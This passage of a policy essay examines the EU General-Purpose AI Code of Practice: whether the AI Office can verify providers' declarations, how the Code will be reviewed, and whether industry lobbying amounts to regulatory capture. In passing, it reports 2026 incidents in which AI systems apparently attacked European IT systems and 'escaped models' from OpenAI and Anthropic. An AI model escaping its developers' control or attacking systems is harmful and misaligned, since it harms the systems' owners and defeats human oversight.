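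### What the AI Office can check

Stan reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect. By a rough calculation with mostly invented numbers, studying the Model Reports would take about 15% of the unit's time. The calculation assumes that providers release 40 models with systemic risk in a year and that two people spend three weeks on the report for each, for a total of 240 person-weeks. If each of the 36 employees works 44 weeks a year, the unit has 1,584 person-weeks available.

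Repeating the companies' tests could take twice the staff time the unit has. If five people spent the Code's suggested minimum of 20 business days, or four weeks, on each of the four compulsory risks, one model would take 80 person-weeks and 40 models would take 3,200. The unit could hire contractors or test a few models thoroughly, but it would have to accept most of the companies' results without checking them.

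Three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this problem in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify what providers declare about, for example, computing power and evaluation results. They also wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with its full powers, up to fines and removing models from the market.

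Computing power is a good example because it determines whether the duties in Article 55 apply automatically. Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. If the chips run at 40% of their capacity on average, training uses about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just over the Act's threshold. At 30%, it uses about 7.8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. An outsider might be able to estimate the number of chips from satellite images or sales figures, but only the company knows what percentage of their capacity it used.

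The letter comes from organisations that campaign for strict enforcement, but their point about verification is sound, and the Commission's questions support it. The letter states as fact that AI systems attacked European IT systems, when the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic whether the incidents had affected the EU.

The AI Office has some ways to learn what companies leave out. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. If employees are willing to come forward, the whistleblower tool may be the most useful of these for checking declarations, because an employee can know that a test result is misleading even when the report looks sound.

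#### New rules for products built on a company's own model

Many signatories sell products as well as models, and the Commission is preparing separate procedural rules for the products. The draft of 12 October 2026 applies when the same company made both the model and the AI system built on it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and several investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies would see the evidence against them only through outside advisers. The Code covers models, so a signatory under investigation for a product could not expect much help from having followed it.

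### Reviewing the Code

Under Article 56, the Commission is to encourage and facilitate the review of codes, and it says in its FAQ that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. Counting from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. The AI Office may review the Code sooner if the technology or the risks change, or if experience with the rules suggests that the text needs changes. The incidents of 2026 would justify an early review on any of these grounds, but no review appears to have begun.

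The Commission has not committed to repeating the open process of 2024 and 2025. It has said that the AI Office may propose a "streamlined process" for updates, which could mean, for example, fewer drafts or fewer participants. Under the FAQ, only signatories are guaranteed to see a new text, which they will receive "for their consideration" with an invitation to sign. Civil society, academics and other companies would be included again only if the Commission chose to include them.

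Signatories may also withdraw at any time, so a company that disliked a stricter version could decline to sign it or leave the Code altogether. The Commission does not say in the FAQ whether a company that refused the update could keep relying on the 2025 text. If it could, a stricter Code would change little at the companies that most needed it. Otherwise, every signatory would have to decide again whether to sign, as in July 2025, but with a year or more of experience of how the AI Office treats signatories and non-signatories.

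## Whether this amounts to regulatory capture

There is good evidence that companies had better access to the drafters than anyone else, and some evidence that they changed the text. Regulatory capture is a more serious charge. It means an industry has steered regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, and proving it requires more than showing that companies lobbied successfully.

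### What capture means

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of capture in 1971, arguing that regulation is "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. The traditional worry was that established companies would use rules to keep out competitors. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 definition, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), is much wider and covers every way special interests influence what the state does. Under that definition, companies captured the Code by changing even one clause, and rightsholders did too if their complaints led the chairs to tighten the rule on piracy sites. The definition is therefore too wide to distinguish harmful concessions from sensible corrections.

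Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offer a narrower one. For them, capture requires a consistent or repeated shift away from the public interest and towards the industry's, which the industry must have intended and brought about by its own actions. It isn't enough that the industry benefits, because companies can also benefit from a regulator's mistake or from rules that serve everyone. A single bad concession would not be enough either. To prove capture, they argue, a critic should provide:

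- a model of the public interest, stated clearly enough that others could show it to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from the public interest and towards the industry's
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Carpenter and Moss concede that this standard may miss real cases, but they think false accusations are far more common. They have doubts even about the US case that comes closest to meeting the standard, the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over which airlines could enter the market.

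One of Carpenter and Moss's historical examples resembles the evidence on the Code. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the railroad commission, because the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted. The lobby papers from Google and Microsoft are somewhat better evidence, since they show that the companies acted and what they wanted. They don't show that the companies knowingly pushed the text away from the public interest, which Carpenter and Moss also require for capture, because a company may have sincerely believed that a measure was useless.

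Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best possible code would bring the public a net benefit of €500 million a year. If industry pressure cut this to €300 million, the capture would be weak, because the public would still be better off than with no code. If the pressure produced a code that did more harm than good, the capture would be strong, and the public would do better to scrap or replace it. STM, the publishers' association, said that no code would be better than the third draft, which would fit strong capture if industry pressure was to blame. Most other critics wanted to strengthen the Code.

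Regulators can also listen to companies, and even give way to them, without being captured. If the chairs drop a proposed test because engineers show them that nobody can run it, they are using industry expertise. Giving up a useful measure to win signatures for a code that still protects people is a compromise. The chairs' decision to stop asking for companies' internal safety reports may even be a case where industry influence on the text benefited the public.

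### What studies of AI companies have found

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied industry influence on AI policy. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, before work on the Code began. The interviews were mostly about the United States, though three were with people from EU civil society and one was with a British expert. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The table shows the mechanisms of influence that came up most often.

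| Mechanism | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying through meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from policymakers' respect for technical or social prestige | 7 |
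| Media capture | Influencing coverage, for instance through sponsored content | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence companies had. The sample was small and not random, and the counts show which mechanisms the experts considered important, not how effective those mechanisms are.

Still, the prominence of agenda-setting suggests that comparing the Code's drafts could miss some of the industry's influence. One interviewee worried that companies' own safety policies and voluntary commitments were setting the agenda for regulation. Under the Code, each company describes in advance how it will handle dangerous capabilities, as leading companies already did in their own policies. If the chairs took this design from the companies, the industry had shaped the Code before the first draft appeared.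 The chairs may also have chosen the design because nobody had a better one.

More recently, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted companies' and governments' tactics into 27 mechanisms of capture in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of which were Reuters stories from around the Act's final negotiations and three international AI summits. This count shows how often the press reported conduct that fitted their categories, and they acknowledge that it doesn't measure the extent of capture or its causes. The categories also leave much to judgement. Two researchers read each article, and before discussing their differences they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

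Birhane and colleagues also write that the Code "was diluted at each stage" until protections for human rights became optional. This fits the third draft, but in the final text the chairs made several measures firmer and required companies to consider risks to fundamental rights. The provider workshops would not count as direct involvement in rulemaking, one of the mechanisms, because that mechanism covers only involvement without a legal mandate, and Article 56 allowed the AI Office to invite providers. Showing an unpublished draft to a few companies might count as another mechanism, private meetings.

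In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They were looking for information capture, in which companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of the material they submit. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. This result may not hold in Europe, and counting citations doesn't show what persuaded a regulator. Still, the result suggests that the Code's workshops and private meetings deserve more scrutiny than its feedback forms.

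### Shaping the bar and lowering it

The case against the companies' role in the Code rests on four claims:

1. Providers had access to the drafters that others lacked.
2. Providers moved the text in their direction.
3. The AI Office uses the text to judge whether providers comply.
4. The text asks for less than the Act or the public interest requires.

Claims 1 to 3 support the conclusion that companies helped shape the standard by which the AI Office judges them, but they don't show that companies weakened it. Suppose a draft gave companies two days to report an incident and they persuaded the chairs to allow five. If it takes four days to find out what happened, a report after two would be guesswork, and the longer deadline might protect the public just as well. The change would have weakened the standard only if the Act or the public interest required a faster report. A stricter early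 draft isn't enough to show that companies weakened the standard, because the draft may have asked for too much.

To count as capture, a weakness must also be in something the companies changed. The exemption for missing energy data probably falls short of what the Act requires, but nobody appears to have traced it to a company's request. The chairs clearly took providers' objections to external evaluation into account, but Article 55 doesn't expressly require outside testers. The best candidate for a requirement that companies weakened is the copyright check on third-party datasets, which the chairs deleted after companies objected. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law as a whole.

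#### Access

Defenders of the workshops can reply that the Act gave providers a special role and that the chairs needed their knowledge. A theoretical model in *Regulatory capture and quality* (2017) partly supports them. In the model, an interest group has more reason to produce useful information if it has some chance of swaying the regulator, so making the regulator immune to influence is not generally the best choice. But the model's ideal regulator also starts out more opposed to the group than the politicians in charge are. The chairs, mostly academics, may have fitted this description, though nobody seems to have measured their initial views. Defenders who make this argument also accept that providers had special access, since they are arguing that it was justified.

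*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) repeats the more serious allegation, that a few US companies had privileged access near the end. Its source for this is the June 2025 opinion piece that Oueslati wrote with Paul Nemitz, so the allegation still has no independent confirmation.

#### Changes to the text

Carpenter (2014) warns in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, that a rule can match an industry's wishes without regulatory capture. The regulator may have given a legitimate interest its due weight, or the industry and the public may have wanted the same thing. The deletion of the performance indicators could be an example, since some of them rewarded paperwork more than safety.

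This objection can be answered well for external evaluation, because the chairs themselves linked their changes to providers' concerns. The Code's text also changed, which doesn't always happen when officials acknowledge comments. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 US federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. The claim holds for external evaluation and is plausible for third-party datasets, but the evidence is weaker for most other measures.

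#### The Code as a measure of compliance

Legally, following the Code is only evidence of compliance. But the Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories adhere to it, so in practice supervision starts with the Code. Companies gain more from concessions in the text when the Commission looks beyond the Code less often.

#### Whether the bar is too low

It is hard to show that the rules achieve too little when people disagree about what they should achieve. In 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues heard 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but other goals included community empowerment, innovation and legal certainty. The AI Office and the AI Board also found that the Code adequately covered the Act's duties.

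That finding concerned the Code as a whole, and critics can still compare individual measures with the Act. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using statutes as a measure of the public interest, so that capture means shifting policy away from what legislators intended. This test works well for energy data, where the Act is fairly specific, but badly for systemic risk, because Article 55 doesn't say how much risk is acceptable.

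Lobbying may also have affected the Act itself. In two separate interviews, experts told Wei and colleagues that Cédric O, a former French official, had co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. If companies had already weakened the Act, a code that matched it perfectly could still fail to serve the public interest.

#### A regulator on the industry's side

Capture would mean that the chairs or the Commission repeatedly put the industry's interests ahead of the public's, so it would not be proved by companies weakening one measure. The evidence is mixed. The chairs softened the Transparency chapter throughout its last revision, and Commissioner Virkkunen promised a Code without extra burdens. But the chairs also kept external evaluation compulsory when the industry wanted it to be voluntary, and they tightened several copyright measures in the final months.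 The Commission refused to pause the duties and has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about their escaped models.

Companies therefore helped shape the Code's standards, and they may well have weakened those for third-party datasets. Nobody has shown that they captured the Code as a whole. Weak capture of particular measures is hard to rule out while so many of the records are secret.

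### Three hard cases

If the chairs had written the same Code without meeting a company or reading a lobby paper, it would not be capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the industry would have done nothing. But a novelist whose pirated book ended up in an unchecked dataset would be no better protected, so a complaint that the Code is too weak doesn't need proof of capture. Capture is harder to judge if the chairs softened a measure because they expected companies to refuse to sign. A public threat such as Meta's is an action by the industry and could meet the definition. If the chairs had only guessed how companies would react, the industry would have influenced the text without taking any action.

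Capture can also produce a strict code. If complying costs €20 million a year, a company with a turnover of €40 billion spends 0.05% of its turnover, while one with a turnover of €100 million spends 20%. The larger company might welcome such a code because it drives the smaller one out of the market. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them.

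There is little sign that companies sought stricter rules in the Code to keep out competitors, because the known lobby papers asked for lighter duties. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. Moss and Carpenter likewise find it hard to reconcile modern regulation with the old picture of capture, in which powerful companies always buy protection from competitors. But such lobbying remains possible, so a strict measure does not by itself prove that the drafters were independent of the industry.

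The Commission might also have wanted a weak Code for its own reasons, such as avoiding US tariffs. If it would have insisted on one even without lobbying, the industry did not cause the result and there was no capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Birhane and colleagues might still see capture, because their mechanisms include governments adopting the industry's framing of an issue. Counting this as capture can help reveal influence through ideas, but it risks treating every official who sincerely prefers lighter rules as captured.

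The Commission's motives were probably mixed, since companies were lobbying it while it was putting more weight on competitiveness. Carpenter and Moss require only that the industry caused an appreciable part of the shift, so a political motive doesn't rule out capture. Anyone alleging capture would still have to show how much the companies contributed.

### Broad support and unclear responsibility

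Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accuse the companies of using structural advantages to weaken the Code. Gardhouse and colleagues are more concerned with the design of the Act. They argue that it relies unusually heavily on standards and codes, gives industry a large part in shaping both, and leaves providers wide discretion in applying them. They fear this could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little human supervision. They call the arrangement self-regulation. The term fits companies' freedom to set their own risk tiers better than it fits the drafting, which the independent chairs controlled. Their concern about discretion would apply even if no company had lobbied over the Code.

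The copyright co-chair is more favourable, and considers the Code's "input legitimacy" (legitimacy based on who had a say) fairly solid because stakeholders, independent experts, the Commission and the member states supported it. But the co-chair admits that accountability is unclear, because there was no formal vote and no single body controlled the drafting, the signing and the approval. This admission is more convincing because the co-chair helped write the Code and so has a reason to think well of it.

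A rightsholder who wanted to know why the check on third-party datasets disappeared would not get an explanation. The chairs may not discuss the details, the AI Office can truthfully say that independent experts wrote the text, and the companies can truthfully say that they only gave their opinion. Dividing responsibility this way makes capture harder to detect, though it may also make capture harder to achieve, since a company has to win over more people.

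### What the remedies would fix

Several reforms could make the next revision of the Code fairer or easier to check. Each addresses a different objection to the companies' role.

| Remedy | What it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published minutes of provider workshops | Who had access, and what they asked for | What companies said in private calls and emails |
| Equal access to workshops and drafts | Providers' special access | Companies' larger policy teams |
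| Disclosed lobby papers | Whether changes match requests | Whether the requests caused the changes |
| Written reasons for each major change | Why the text changed | Whether the stated reasons were the real ones |
| Independent review of adequacy | Whether the Code asks for too little | How much risk is acceptable where the Act sets no limit |

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency requirements would be enough to curb industry influence. But transparency about the Code would at least help settle disputes about what happened, and it could clear the chairs of a false accusation. Written reasons for changes would probably add the most for the least effort. The chairs' short explanation of the changes to external evaluation is better evidence than any of the lobby papers, and a similar note on third-party datasets might have settled the most important open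 question about the copyright chapter.

Equal access would matter most before the first draft. One EU expert told Wei and colleagues that this period may be the most important because it fixes what the law will look like. Providers had a workshop at that stage, but civil society did not. Birhane and colleagues point to binding rules for contacts between governments and industry, an idea from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The AI Office could record every meeting and make sure that no company saw a draft before the other participants did. A complete separation would not suit the Code, since the drafters need information that providers have.

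None of these reforms would reduce a company's power to refuse to sign. To do that, the Commission would need a credible alternative to the Code, such as common rules it had prepared in advance or a demanding and predictable test for companies that use their own methods.

An independent review would most directly test whether the Code requires too little. The Commission now organises the drafting, assesses the result and enforces the Act, so it has an interest in finding its own project adequate. The scientific panel could instead compare each measure with the duty it is meant to cover and publish its findings before the Commission decides. Such a review would probably have caught the energy exemption.

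The panel could also help decide what counts as a good safety test. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) proposes that a group of vetted independent researchers, possibly within the panel, maintain standards for evaluating models. These standards would require, for example, that others can reproduce a test and that its results hold outside the laboratory. Unlike the existing Signatory Taskforce, which consists of companies, this group could keep providers from defining best practice among themselves. Better tests would measure risk more accurately, but each company would still decide how much risk to accept unless the Code or the AI Office set a common limit.
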